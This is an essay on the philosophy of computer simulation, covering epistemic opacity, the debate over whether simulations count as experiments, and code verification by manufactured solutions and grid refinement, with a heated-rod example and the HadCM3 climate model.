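# The epistemology of computer simulation as a precedent for trusting opaque models

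## How a computer simulation is built and why no one can follow it through

A computer simulation is a program that computes, step by step, how a mathematical model of some system behaves. The system may be a storm, a galaxy, a bridge or an epidemic, and philosophers call it the target system. Scientists mostly use simulation when they trust their equations but cannot solve them by hand, or when the target is too large, distant or dangerous for an experiment.

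Computer simulation began in nuclear physics and meteorology just after the Second World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013). In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), the philosopher Humphreys places two turning points in the mid-1940s. One was the first use of electronic computers for Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by drawing many random samples. Weapons physicists used them to follow neutrons through fissile material. The other was a suggestion by John Mauchly, a designer of the early American computer ENIAC, that the machine could step through equations of change as well as do routine arithmetic. (Humphreys takes this from a participant's memoir and does not vouch for it.) In 1950 a group around Jule Charney and John von Neumann used ENIAC to compute weather forecasts. Researchers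 in both fields already had the equations but had no way to do the arithmetic.

### From the laws of air to a number

Climate modelling is a good example of how a simulation gets from the laws of physics to a specific number. The running example in Beisbart's *Opacity thought through* (2021) is HadCM3, a climate model from the Met Office, the British weather service. It joins a model of the atmosphere to a model of the ocean, and the two exchange information once per simulated day. In one application, it projected a rise in global average sea level of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100.

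The physical laws behind a weather simulation are old and well established. Air keeps its mass as it moves. It accelerates under pressure, gravity and friction according to Newton's second law, it warms or cools as energy enters or leaves, and its pressure, density and temperature obey the gas law. Modellers treat air as a continuous fluid with a wind, temperature, pressure and humidity at every point, and the laws then become differential equations, which give the rate at which each quantity changes at a point. Describing air with these few quantities instead of tracking its molecules loses little, because molecular detail averages out at any scale that matters to the weather.

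These equations have no known general solution, so forecasters have no formula for calculating the weather on a future date from today's weather. Nor can a computer work through the infinitely many points of a continuous fluid. Modellers therefore use discretisation, which replaces the continuous equations with arithmetic on a finite grid of points and time steps.

Heat spreading along a metal rod shows the idea in miniature. The law of heat conduction is ∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x². In words, the temperature T at a place changes at a rate proportional to the curvature of the temperature profile there, and α measures how readily heat spreads in the metal. Now mark five evenly spaced points on the rod and keep both ends in ice. On this grid the law becomes an update rule:

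new T = T + r × (left neighbour − 2T + right neighbour), where r = αΔt/Δx²

Here Δt is the length of a time step and Δx is the distance between points. Suppose r is ¼ and only the middle of the rod is hot at the start.

| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| After one step | 0 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| After two steps | 0 | 25 | 37.5 | 25 | 0 |

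The temperature at the middle point is 100 + ¼(0 − 200 + 0) = 50 after the first step and 50 + ¼(25 − 100 + 25) = 37.5 after the second. Heat spreads outwards and flows into the ice, as expected.

But the rule also brings in behaviour that has nothing to do with metal. On the grid, heat travels exactly one point per step, whereas in the continuous equation it begins to reach every part of the rod at once. A time step that is too long can also produce impossible temperatures. With r = 1, the first step gives 0, 100, −100, 100, 0 and the second gives 0, −200, 300, −200, 0, although the rod is supposed to be cooling in ice. Keeping r at ½ or below prevents these swings. But r depends on the square of the spacing, so anyone who halves the spacing must cut the time step to a quarter to keep r the same, which takes eight times the arithmetic. Even with a good choice of r, as the Stanford Encyclopedia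 of Philosophy points out, the computer only approximates the solution of the original equations, to a degree that modellers hope is acceptable.

For the atmosphere, the points become cells in three dimensions. A grid of cells 100 kilometres across, stacked in 50 layers over the whole globe, has about 2.5 million cells. With a time step of ten minutes, one simulated year takes about 134 billion cell updates, each involving several quantities. A person checking one update per second without a break would need more than four thousand years to check them all.

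A grid this coarse also misses individual fair-weather clouds, which may be only a kilometre wide, yet clouds reflect sunlight, trap heat and make rain. Modellers approximate these effects by parameterisation, which uses a simplified formula in place of processes too small or complex to compute directly. A simple rule of this kind might leave a cell free of cloud until its average humidity reaches 80 per cent, then increase the cover until it fills the cell at 100 per cent. No law of physics yields the figure of 80, so the model is no longer derived from physical law alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, considerations from outside both mathematics and theory may settle such values.

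Programmers next write the grid rules and the parameterisations as code. A compiler translates the code into machine instructions, and a particular computer carries them out with numbers of limited precision. A different language, compiler or machine can give different results, so the figure of 0.44 comes from this program running on this computer, and only indirectly from the equations on paper. *Computer simulations in science and engineering* (Durán, 2019) describes a simulation model as an amalgam of many models, each with its own scales, input parameters and protocols. Software engineers keep such an amalgam manageable by hiding the inner details of one part from people who work on another.

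To run the program, scientists supply a starting state and any inputs the model does not compute, such as a scenario of future greenhouse gas emissions. The program produces numbers, usually a great many, which the scientists turn into maps and animations. These often look like the output of an instrument, so people can easily forget that the values were computed, not measured.

The output of the run must still be interpreted, and Beisbart distinguishes it from the outcome and the result. The output is the number 0.44. The outcome is a statement about the model, that in HadCM3 the sea rises by 0.44 metres. The result is a claim about the Earth, that a given course of emissions would raise the real sea by about that much. Moving from output to outcome requires only a convention about what each variable stands for, but moving from there to the result requires a reason to think that the model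 and the Earth behave alike in this respect, which the run itself does not supply.

### Epistemic opacity

Nobody can vouch for every figure in HadCM3, as someone who worked the rod example by hand could. Humphreys gave this condition its standard name and definition. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know at t every epistemically relevant element of the process, meaning every element that bears on whether its results are right. Opacity in this sense is common, and learning can often remove it. Bookbinding, for example, is opaque to most readers, but they could learn it if they cared to. Humphreys therefore defined a stronger notion, in which a process is essentially epistemically opaque to X if X's own nature makes it impossible for X to know all those elements. He holds that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to human beings,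 and that this was new, because before the 1940s no one could automate the route from theory to application so thoroughly that parts of it became inaccessible to everybody.

The definition doesn't specify what the relevant elements are. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, propose to read them as the steps of a justification. A program run is then something like a very long argument from starting conditions to final state. It is opaque to a person who can neither access all its steps nor survey them, that is, check them in a finite time. A climate simulation is opaque to everyone, but a program that prints a greeting is not opaque to someone who understands the hardware, because she could justify each step.

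Beisbart argues against Humphreys that whether a computation counts as opaque depends on how finely one divides it. A scientist may well know the elements if they are large, such as the state of the model at each date, but if they are single additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant. He grants that Durán and Formanek avoid this problem, because a human cannot check the whole computation however it is divided. But he thinks they only restate the familiar fact that nobody can check a simulation by hand, and leave out the part of opacity that concerns understanding. He proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise.

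The dispute is partly verbal, but it helps to separate three quite different causes of opacity that the one word tends to run together.

The most obvious reason no one can follow a simulation through is the number of steps. Humphreys's main point was that the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce. In Durán's thought experiment, someone who stopped a simulation midway and looked inside could not reconstruct how it had reached that state or predict what it would do next. More effort would not help much, because checking the steps would take four thousand years.

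A simulation can also be opaque because many people built it. The people who understand the ocean part of a climate model are seldom those who wrote its cloud rules, and expertise in one field does not carry over to the rest. Beisbart credits this point to the philosopher Cyrille Imbert. Jebeile and Crucifix (2020), in *Multi model ensembles in climate science*, offer two readings of a climate model, one of which treats it as an accumulation of expert judgements from a long history of decisions about what to represent and how. Some of this opacity looks avoidable. Julian Newman, a critic of Humphreys, argues that well-designed modular software is not opaque, and that opacity is a symptom of poor engineering. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also produces opacity, since modular design works by hiding details from those who do not need them. They seem right, though good modular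 design surely makes errors easier to find. Divided labour is in any case a milder problem than a computation that no one can survey, because somebody at least knows each part of the model.

The remaining cause is that modellers cannot always explain a model's success. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, take this point from Eric Winsberg's 2018 book on climate science, which observes that those who build and use climate models do not always fully understand which features account for the models' successes and failures. They stress that this complaint is more general than one about the number of steps. Beisbart illustrates the difference with a thought experiment about a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every computation in a run. She may still not grasp how the steps fit together, and she may be unable to say what would have happened had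 one of them been different. The same problem arises with the figure of 0.44 metres. In one sense it is not hard to know why the model gave that figure, since it followed from the starting state and the model's equations, provided the program worked as intended. But usually the only way to find out what the figure would have been under a different cloud rule is to change the rule and run the model again.

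These causes can occur separately. A simulation of a rod with a billion grid points has far too many steps for anyone to follow, yet one person can write the program in an afternoon, and anyone who knows the law of heat conduction can explain why it works. A model small enough to check by hand might match observations for reasons that its maker cannot give. Unexplained success is probably the most serious of the three for trust, because a modeller who does not know why a model has worked so far has little idea what conditions will make it fail.

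### Learned models, and the question of trust

A learned model is one whose input-output rule an algorithm fits to data, whereas a simulation's rule comes mostly from theory. For the rod, instead of deriving the update rule from the law of heat conduction, one could record a real rod's temperatures at many pairs of moments and have an algorithm look for the three weights, one for a point and one for each neighbour, that best predict the point's next temperature. With enough good data, the weights would settle near ¼, ½ and ¼, the rule used above, even though the algorithm was never given the law. A physicist could still recognise the law from three weights, but modern neural networks have millions or more. According to *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, training adjusts the weights automatically, there are too many to monitor, and it is very hard to tell which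 patterns in the data the finished model uses. Humphreys has a separate term, "representational opacity", for the way neural networks encode what they have learned, as *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) recounts. The contrast between simulations and learned models is not absolute, since a climate model also contains numbers that theory did not dictate, like the 80 per cent in the cloud rule. But a simulation starts from principles that scientists had reason to accept before the program existed, which a learned model need not do.

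Practitioners have long had names for the checks they make on simulations. In verification, they check whether the program computes a good approximate solution to the intended equations. In validation, they check whether the model represents its target well enough for a stated purpose.

Neither amounts to following the computation through, so a sceptic may doubt the result. But if believing a result required surveying every step that led to it, hardly anyone would have good reason to believe a climate projection, or much else in computational science. Durán and Formanek draw a comparison with mathematicians, who make claims about all the natural numbers without inspecting each one. They rely on methods such as induction, and someone had to ask what made those methods trustworthy too. Scientists have relied on simulations for some eighty years without being able to survey them, so presumably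 they have had other grounds for believing the results. The question is what those grounds are and whether they justify the belief.

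## Whether a computer simulation is an experiment

One possible ground for trusting a simulation is that it is a kind of experiment, so scientists can believe its results for the same reasons they believe experimental ones. Scientists often call their runs "numerical experiments" and the output "data", and they change one setting at a time to see what follows, much as they would in a laboratory. The idea goes back at least to von Neumann. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he remarked that physicists were performing many difficult experiments only to find facts that they should, in principle, have been able to derive from theory. Once computers took over some of that work, it was natural to think of their runs as experiments too.

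The argument that simulations can be trusted because they are experiments combines two theses. The identity thesis is that computer simulations are literally experiments. The dependence thesis is that if they are experiments, that would be a good reason to believe their results about the world. Stronger versions make it the best reason, or the only one. It is possible to accept either thesis without the other, but only the two together would provide a ground for trust. Someone who accepts the strongest version of dependence but rejects identity must conclude that simulations give no good reason to believe anything about the world. Someone who rejects dependence can treat whether simulations are experiments as a question about words.

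### The case for identity

Stephen Norton and Frederick Suppe defended both theses in a 2001 essay on atmospheric modelling. On their account, a simulation is valid when, roughly, the computer's successive states mirror those of a base model, and the model's states mirror those of the physical system. They argued that the computer then works as an instrument for probing the real system, and that its output counts as empirical data.

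The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, doubts whether many real simulations meet these conditions. Even the heated rod seems to fail a strict reading of them, since heat on its grid does not spread quite as the continuous law requires. Serious models depart further from their targets. *Simulated Experiments* (Winsberg 2003) describes simulations of supersonic flow in which important effects around a shock wave are too small for any workable grid, so modellers add assumptions that contradict the theory they started from. If a simulation must mirror its target exactly to count as an experiment, hardly any simulation qualifies.

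The philosopher R. I. G. Hughes had a looser reason for comparing simulation to experiment. He distinguished simulation from mere calculation by its "mimetic" character, meaning that scientists describe the results as though describing the physical system, and the images look like photographs of it. Winsberg thinks this resemblance is too superficial to matter. A programmer could add vivid graphics even to Hughes's own example of mere calculation, the orbits of three bodies under gravity.

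Winsberg finds a better resemblance in what scientists do with the output. If they can solve an equation on paper, they get a formula that shows how one quantity depends on another. A simulation gives them only a large set of numbers. To find the same dependence, they must run many trials with different settings and analyse the results with statistics and images, as laboratory workers do. They must also keep looking for errors, because the simulation relies on approximations, and support for the theory is therefore not enough to justify trusting the results. These similarities are real, but an investigator can also use laboratory methods on something that has no bearing on the world.

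Wendy Parker, a philosopher who has written widely on climate models, offered the most straightforward argument that simulation studies are experiments. She defines an experiment as an investigation in which someone intervenes on a system and observes what changes, and a simulation as a sequence of states that represents another sequence of states. She argues that a computer is a physical system, and that a scientist who sets its starting state and watches it run is intervening on it and observing it, so a simulation study is a material experiment.

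This seems correct, given her definitions. But the scientist intervenes on the computer, and directly learns how that programmed machine behaves. Barberousse, Franceschelli and Imbert (2008), in *Computer simulations as experiments*, try to explain how simulations inform us about their targets by what the states of the computation represent. They deny that the machine's physical character explains this. An experiment on a computer could produce HadCM3's figure of 0.44 metres without giving anyone a reason to expect the sea to rise by that much. The identity thesis can therefore be true without providing any ground for trust, which counts heavily against the dependence thesis.

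### Whether it matters what the thing is made of

Opponents of the identity thesis often say that experimenters work on nature itself. In a 1999 textbook on social simulation, Nigel Gilbert and Klaus Troitzsch wrote that an experimenter controls the actual object of interest, while in a simulation "one is experimenting with a model rather than the phenomenon itself".

In *A tale of two methods*, Winsberg (2008) tests this claim on two imaginary physicists. One sends shock waves through a tank of fluid that contains gas bubbles, and the other programs a computer to simulate such flows. Both want to understand the supersonic jets that form when a black hole draws in gas, but neither has a jet to work on. Much of experimental science likewise studies one thing to learn about another, as when Mendel bred peas to learn about heredity in general, including in human beings.

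For philosophers, the "object" of an experiment is what the investigator manipulates, and the "target" is what she wants to learn about. An experiment has internal validity if she learns about the object without outside interference. It has external validity if what she learns also holds for the target. Both of Winsberg's physicists need an argument for external validity, so the second is not the only one working with a stand-in.

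Still, the tank seems closer to the jet than the computer does, because the tank holds fluids of different densities that flow past each other, while the computer is silicon and wire. Francesco Guala and Mary Morgan, who both write about experiments in economics, argued for a version of this view. For Guala, an experiment shares a deep material similarity with its target, so the same causes operate in both, while a simulation shares only an abstract, formal similarity. Morgan added that inferences from experiments are stronger because the experimental object and the world are made of the same stuff. The view fits economics well, because the subjects in a laboratory and the participants in a market are both people.

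Parker replied that the similarities that matter are those relevant to the question, and that these need not be material. Her example was weather forecasting, and some basic physics supports it. Suppose someone wants to predict tomorrow's weather over a region and builds a tank one metre high, with real air and water above a scale model of the landscape. In the atmosphere, unsaturated air cools by about one degree for every hundred metres it rises, because it expands as the pressure falls, and this cooling forms many clouds. Air rising through the tank would cool by only a hundredth of a degree, so the tank would have almost no chance of producing the right clouds, despite being made of the right materials. A forecasting program contains no air, but it can compute the cooling over ten kilometres of height, starting from today's measured conditions, so a forecaster has far better reason to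 rely on it than on the tank.

Material similarity is also hard to define. Winsberg points out that engineers simulate silicon devices on computers with silicon processors. The object and the target share a material, but this does not support the inference, since the simulation would run equally well on a gallium arsenide processor.

A case from biology is more damaging to the materiality thesis. *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege* (Parke 2014) discusses the twelve populations of *E. coli* that Richard Lenski's group founded from a single cell in 1988 and has kept evolving in flasks. By 10,000 generations, mutation rates in three of the populations had risen about a hundredfold. The researchers worked out the mechanism and inferred that it might also operate in disease-causing *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. That inference relies on the close kinship between the laboratory bacteria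 and the wild ones, as Guala and Morgan would expect.

But Lenski and his colleagues drew a second inference from the same flasks. Average cell size had grown in jumps. In one population it was stable for 300 generations, rose by more than a quarter over the next 100, and then levelled off again. The researchers attributed the jumps to rare beneficial mutations that spread quickly, and suggested that the same process might explain abrupt changes in the fossil record. This inference depends on whether the fossil organisms lived in constant environments and whether their beneficial mutations were rare, and hardly at all on what the organisms were made of. So laboratory work on living organisms can depend on the formal kind of similarity that was supposed to distinguish simulations. Parke grants that there are plausible arguments for calling the second study a simulation, but she thinks the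 label should make no difference to how anyone judges the inference.

### A difference in the reasons given

Winsberg also objects that Guala's definition counts an investigation as an experiment only when the material similarity actually exists. This means that no experiment can fail for lack of that similarity, and that scientists may be unable to tell whether they are doing an experiment. For example, Galileo used an object dropped from the mast of a moving ship to argue about objects dropped from towers on a moving Earth. A critic who doubted that the same causes operate in both cases would have had to call the ship study a simulation, which seems wrong.

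Winsberg therefore distinguishes simulations from experiments by the background knowledge that scientists use to argue that the object can stand in for the target. Experimenters often rely on the belief that the object and target are of the same kind, while simulationists rely on the belief that they know how to build good models of the target. The second physicist's background knowledge includes the theory of fluids, physical intuition (for example, that a river's flow stays close to a steady state) and computational techniques that have worked before.

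This proposal deals sensibly with simulations that involve no computer. Some physicists study black holes by observing a fluid in the laboratory. The fluid is as material as anything in an experiment, but they think they can learn about black holes from it because their best models of the two have a similar mathematical structure. On Winsberg's account that makes it a simulation, which is also what physicists call it.

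His account does not rank the two methods, so either physicist might have the better case. The first physicist's case depends on how closely the tank reproduces conditions in space, how much noise the apparatus adds, and how well it has performed in the past. The second's depends on how credible the underlying model is, how fine the grid is, and which forces the program leaves out.

Margaret Morrison defends simulation by comparing it to scientific measurement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that much experimental work in particle physics and astrophysics takes place after the instrument has collected the data. An astronomer records light from a star, places the values in a large theoretical framework, varies the parameters and compares the results. Simulationists do much the same. Anyone who says this method cannot produce knowledge about the world must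 therefore say the same of much respected physics.

Ramón Alvarado, a philosopher of computing, regards this as a deflationary argument: it lowers experiment to the level of simulation rather than raising simulation to the level of experiment, and it does not explain how either relates to the target. Morrison is surely right that experimenters depend on models, but the parallel is also incomplete. The astronomer's analysis may be full of modelling, but it starts with light from the star. If the star had been different in some way that nobody expected, the light might have been different too, whereas a simulation of the star would have produced the same numbers unless someone changed the program or its inputs.

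### Surprise

Morgan tried to capture this difference by saying that simulations can surprise scientists, but only experiments can also confound them. A modeller sets the limits of what her model can do, so she can in principle trace any unexpected result back to what she put in. People in an economics laboratory, however, are free to behave in ways that existing theory cannot explain.

Parke disagrees that surprise separates experiments from simulations. Modellers often use code that they did not write, and large teams build models that no member fully understands. Even knowing all of a model's rules does not mean knowing their consequences, which is why people run it. One of her examples is Avida, a program in which small self-copying programs, or "digital organisms", compete for computing resources. Researchers wanted to study a population that could not adapt, so they ran a copy of each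 new mutant in a test environment and deleted the original if the mutation was beneficial. The population still adapted, because some organisms had evolved to perform worse in response to the test environment's inputs and so escaped deletion.

This refutes the view that a programmer cannot be surprised by her own program, but Adrian Currie has defended a version of Morgan's claim that does not depend on anyone's state of mind. He treats the relevant surprise as a form of progress in knowledge, and holds that experiments are distinctive because they can produce it by bringing theory into contact with the world.

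Another of Parke's examples shows the difference. The geneticist Barbara McClintock was studying the patterns on maize when she discovered that genes can move from one place on a chromosome to another. Most biologists had believed that genes had fixed positions. A simulation of maize written before her discovery would presumably have given every gene a fixed position, and no number of runs would have shown the mistake. Researchers learned something about Avida from the Avida result, and perhaps about evolution wherever similar conditions hold, but the result could not have revealed a mechanism of inheritance in living organisms that the program left out. Parke allows that material systems are probably better for uncovering hidden mechanisms at the molecular level. She adds that surprise does not by itself justify a conclusion, and that scientists testing a definite hypothesis use controls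 partly to prevent surprises.

### Whether experiment is superior

Experiments can register what nobody has thought of, which suggests that they might be better evidence than simulations after all. Roush (2017), in *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation*, argues that they are when the comparison is fair. Both investigators must be asking the same definite question about the actual world, with the same skill, suitable equipment and the same background knowledge.

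Her main example is a series of experiments by Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden, published in 1909 and 1910. They fired alpha particles, which are helium atoms stripped of their electrons, at very thin gold foil. Physicists knew the particles' charge and that they were about 8,000 times as heavy as an electron. They also knew that atoms contain positive charge, but not how it was arranged. In the leading model, it was spread evenly through the atom. Geiger and Marsden found that a few particles bounced almost straight back, and in 1911 Ernest Rutherford explained this by proposing that the atom has a small, dense nucleus.

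A simulationist in 1909 who knew exactly what Geiger and Marsden knew could program the particles with the right mass and charge, but she would also have to choose a model of the atom, and that choice would help determine where the particles went. Spreading the charge evenly would produce one pattern, and concentrating it in the centre would produce another. She could work out what each hypothesis implied, but not which pattern real gold produces. Geiger and Marsden could observe that pattern without knowing the atom's structure, because the gold they used already had that structure.

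The same holds for the heated rod. Someone with a rod of an unknown alloy can heat it and watch how fast it cools, but the update rule cannot be used to calculate this rate until someone supplies a value for α.

Guala had already noticed that experimenters can treat part of a system as a black box in this way, and thought that shared material made it legitimate. Roush disagrees, because a tyre and a ball may both be made of rubber and still roll differently. The physicists could generalise because they had good reason to think that all gold atoms are alike, even in properties that nobody had yet discovered. Gold is a natural kind that supports predictions about unknown properties. A manufactured kind can also support such predictions, which is why buyers can learn about a model of tyre from tests on a few of them. Roush concludes that experiment is superior when the answer depends on something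 the experimenter does not know and does not need to know, and when the sample and the target belong to a kind whose members can be trusted to share it.

Roush thinks a simulation can be just as good as an experiment when nothing unknown affects the answer. Many cases in practice fall in between, such as protein folding. Biologists simulate folding because experiments cannot yet follow every atom through the process. They know a lot about the individual atoms but less about the combined forces in a long chain, so they check whether the simulation reproduces what they can measure, such as the rate of folding and the final shape. The more of these it gets right, the more they trust it about the stages they cannot observe. Roush holds that observing those stages directly would still be better, if it were possible.

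Parke's position is closer to this than the titles of the two papers suggest. She denies that calling a study an experiment shows anything in general about the quality of its evidence, but agrees that experiments tend to be better when scientists know little about a target. She also argues that an experiment would add nothing when chemists want to know how replacing one atom in a familiar molecule will change its angles, because they already know enough about bonds to calculate the answer. Their remaining disagreement is mainly about whether the general comparison is worth making. Roush thinks it is, because the choice between methods can affect what scientists will be able to learn later. If governments destroyed the last stocks of the smallpox virus, for example, no simulation could answer questions that depend on unknown features of the virus.

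Her argument is convincing within its conditions, but those conditions limit its use. Nobody can run a controlled experiment on a second Earth to find out how far the sea will rise by 2100. Such an experiment would be better evidence than HadCM3, but that is no reason to prefer some other experiment that scientists can do. The comparison does help to identify the simulation's weakness, which is that the answer may depend on something about ice or oceans that the modellers do not know.

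### Simulation as argument and as instrument

Beisbart has proposed that a simulation is an argument rather than an experiment. Its premises are the model's equations, the starting state and the other inputs, and its conclusion is the output. The computer carries out an inference that is too long for any person to work through. This can still produce new knowledge, because people do not see everything that follows from what they already believe. Arnold (2011) takes a similar view in *Tools for Evaluating the Consequences of Prior Knowledge, but no Experiments*.

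Monte Carlo methods show the appeal of this view. If a computer scatters a million random points over a square, the fraction that land inside the largest circle that fits in it will be close to π/4. The random trials and margin of error make the procedure look like an experiment, but geometry already determines the answer.

The obvious objection to the argument view is that a simulation contains much more than theory. Roush notes that when its predictions fail, scientists usually revise the program and leave the theory alone, so the program must have some standing independent of the theory. A defender of the argument view can reply that these additions are premises too, for example that a particular approximation works well for a certain kind of flow. That seems a fair reply, but it means that some of the premises are much less secure than the laws of physics, and that someone has to test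 them.

Alvarado proposes that a simulation is an instrument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defines it as an arrangement of concrete computing devices that produces intelligible solutions to an abstract representation, which people designed or hypothesised to mimic another system. Humphreys had earlier required the representation to be correct. Alvarado does not, so a simulation can fail at its task and still be a simulation, just as a faulty thermometer is still a thermometer. Like other instruments, simulations go through a long period of adjustment and calibration during which nobody is sure how good they are. On this view, confidence in the mathematics does not automatically extend to the machine that carries it out, because trust in the machine has to be based on its own performance.

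A thermometer's reading, however, depends on the temperature of whatever it touches, and a simulation has no such contact with its target. Even a weather forecast that starts from today's observations relies on stations, balloons and satellites to make them before the run begins. It is probably best to combine the two proposals and think of a simulation as an instrument for carrying out arguments. One can then ask both whether the instrument works properly and whether the argument's premises are true.

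The physicist with the tank gets new information from a real fluid, but she still has to show that the fluid behaves like a jet of gas near a black hole. If she can't, she has learned only about the tank. The simulationist needs a similar argument and has to make it without new information from nature during the run. If the ocean responded to warming in a way nobody had anticipated, instruments in the water could detect it, but HadCM3 would still give 0.44 metres. The reasons for believing that figure must therefore come from outside the run, from evidence that the program solves its equations properly and that the equations include what matters for sea level.

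## Checking that a code solves its equations (verification)

Suppose the programmer of the heated rod simulation mistypes a constant, so that heat spreads one per cent too slowly. The program still runs and the numbers look sensible. Verification is meant to catch mistakes like this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides it into two tasks. Code verification checks that the code, as written, carries out the intended algorithm, which covers the mistyped constant. Solution verification checks that the algorithm's output is close to the true solution of the original differential equations. This second check covers errors such as a grid that is too coarse, where the program does what its programmer intended but still gives a poor answer.

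### Known answers and invented ones

The most direct test is to run the program on a problem with a known exact solution. If the rod's temperature starts as half a sine wave, with 0 degrees at the ends and 100 in the middle, the exact solution keeps that shape and shrinks exponentially. The middle should cool to 85.71 degrees over one time step of the earlier five-point grid, with r = ¼. The table shows the results of a correct program and the faulty one over the same period. Each finer grid halves the spacing and quarters the time step.

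| | 5 points | 9 points | 17 points | Value approached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 85.36 | 85.62 | 85.69 | 85.71 |
| Faulty program | 85.50 | 85.76 | 85.82 | 85.84 |

On the two coarser grids the faulty program is closer to the truth, because its mistake partly offsets the error from the grid. Anyone who tested on only one of those grids would have preferred the faulty program. The mistake shows up in how the errors change as the grid gets finer. The correct program's error falls from 0.35 to 0.09 to 0.02, shrinking to roughly a quarter of its size each time, while the faulty program's error changes sign and then grows towards 0.13.

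Numerical analysts describe this behaviour by a method's order of accuracy. KTH's *Verifying Numerical Convergence Rates* defines a method as having order p if its error stays below C × hᵖ once h is small enough, where h is the grid spacing or time step and C is a constant. The rod's rule has order 2 when r stays fixed, so halving the spacing should quarter the error. If it doesn't, the code probably has a mistake, even if the answers look good.

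*Code-Verification Techniques for Hypersonic Reacting Flows in Thermochemical Nonequilibrium*, a 2020 paper on flow at many times the speed of sound, notes that exact solutions cover only a small part of the range in which engineers use codes that simulate such flows. Programmers work around this limit with the method of manufactured solutions. They choose a solution first, then alter the problem to fit it.

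For the rod, one might choose a half sine wave that never cools. A real rod in ice would lose heat, so these temperatures do not satisfy the heat equation. Substituting them into it leaves a mismatch at each point of α(π/L)² times the temperature there, where L is the rod's length. The programmer adds that amount to the equation as a source term, which acts like an imaginary heater replacing the lost heat. The half sine wave solves the altered equation exactly, so she can run the code with the source term on finer and finer grids and check whether the error shrinks at the expected rate. *OpenSBLI* (2016), which describes a program that writes flow-simulation code automatically, reports a test of this kind on six ways of approximating spatial derivatives, with orders of accuracy from 2 to 12.

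A manufactured solution need not be physically realistic, because the test is purely mathematical. But it has to be complicated enough to exercise the whole code, as *A High Order Stabilized Solver for the Volume Averaged Navier-Stokes Equations* (2022) points out. That paper uses four test cases of increasing complexity. The rod that never cools would be a poor choice because nothing in it changes with time, so a mistake in the length of the time step could go unnoticed. The hypersonic paper recommends smooth solutions whose derivatives are generally not zero, for much the same reason.

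### Refining the grid

A code that passes these tests can still give a bad answer to a particular problem if the grid is too coarse. Since the true answer to that problem is unknown, modellers run it on several grids and look at how the results approach one another. The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on a NASA website, calls this a grid refinement study.

With three grids, each finer than the last by the same factor r (a different r from the one in the rod's rule), it is possible to estimate the order of accuracy from the results alone. Let f1 be the result on the finest grid, f2 on the middle one and f3 on the coarsest. If the error is close to C × hᵖ, then f1 differs from the true value by Chᵖ, f2 by Chᵖrᵖ and f3 by Chᵖr²ᵖ. The gap between f3 and f2 is therefore rᵖ times the gap between f2 and f1, and solving for p gives

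p = ln[(f3 − f2)/(f2 − f1)] / ln r

Suppose the results are 1.16, 1.04 and 1.01 on three grids, each with half the spacing of the one before. Successive results differ by 0.12 and 0.03, a ratio of 4, so p = ln 4/ln 2 = 2. Richardson extrapolation uses the same assumption to estimate the result on an infinitely fine grid: f1 + (f1 − f2)/(rᵖ − 1) = 1.01 − 0.03/3 = 1.00. The result on the finest grid is therefore probably about 0.01 too high.

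This works only if all three grids are already fine enough for the error to follow hᵖ. The MDO Lab, an aircraft-design group at the University of Michigan, calls this the region of asymptotic convergence. Even in this region, the achieved order may differ from the theoretical one. Many methods for high-speed flow are second-order in smooth regions and first-order at shock waves, so a single run can mix the two. Engineers also often judge convergence by a single total over the whole flow, such as drag. Salas and Atkins, in *On Problems Associated with Grid Convergence of Functionals*, warn that errors in computing this total can interact with errors in the flow calculation and give the wrong order.

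A refinement study also cannot replace code verification. The faulty rod program would pass one, because its three results give a p of about 2 and an extrapolated value of 85.84. The program converges at the proper rate, but to the solution of the wrong equation.

### Where refinement breaks down

In a chaotic system such as the weather, small differences grow until two runs have nothing in common. If errors double every two days, a second-order method on a grid twice as fine starts with a quarter of the error, which takes only two doublings to grow back. The run therefore follows the true solution for only about four more days. No practical grid would be fine enough for the computed weather on a given day fifty years ahead to converge. Modellers can compare long-term averages instead, and these may well converge. But an average over a limited run has some random scatter, which can hide the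 trend used in the formula.

Climate models have a further problem, because their equations may change with the grid. The earlier cloud rule's threshold of 80 per cent average humidity makes sense for a cell 100 kilometres across, because part of the cell may be saturated when the average is well below 100 per cent. Humidity varies much less in a cell one kilometre across, so the threshold should be nearer 100 per cent. If modellers keep it at 80 per cent while they refine the grid, the model may converge to a solution in which clouds form in air that is too dry. If they adjust it, each run solves a slightly different set of equations, and the three results no longer belong to one series. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that modellers sometimes choose equations to cancel errors from the grid, which makes it doubtful that verification and validation are separate tasks.

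The amount of computing required is a more ordinary obstacle. Halving the horizontal grid spacing of a climate model means four times as many columns of air and usually twice as many time steps, so it usually takes eight times as much computing. A comparison of three grids halves the spacing twice, and the finest grid then takes 64 times as much computing as the coarsest. Modellers who have that much computing power would often rather use it to represent more of the climate.

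### Paths that nobody has tested

Convergence tests mostly check the numerical method, but a large scientific program also contains thousands of conditional instructions, such as "if the surface is below freezing, do this, otherwise do that". Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, argue that because of these branches, nobody can know how errors are distributed in any program longer than a few hundred lines.

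Symons and Horner say that in science without software, an investigator can use statistics on a random sample, often of about a hundred cases, to estimate how common errors are. They think this fails for software because the statistical theory assumes random variables, which don't account for the branching that decides which instructions a program executes. The only general alternative is to test every path through the program. Each two-way branch doubles the number of paths, so 100 independent branches give 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. They estimate one branch for every ten lines, so a 1,000-line program has that many paths. At one test per second, testing them all would take about 10¹³ times the age of the universe. Most scientific programs have more than 50,000 lines.

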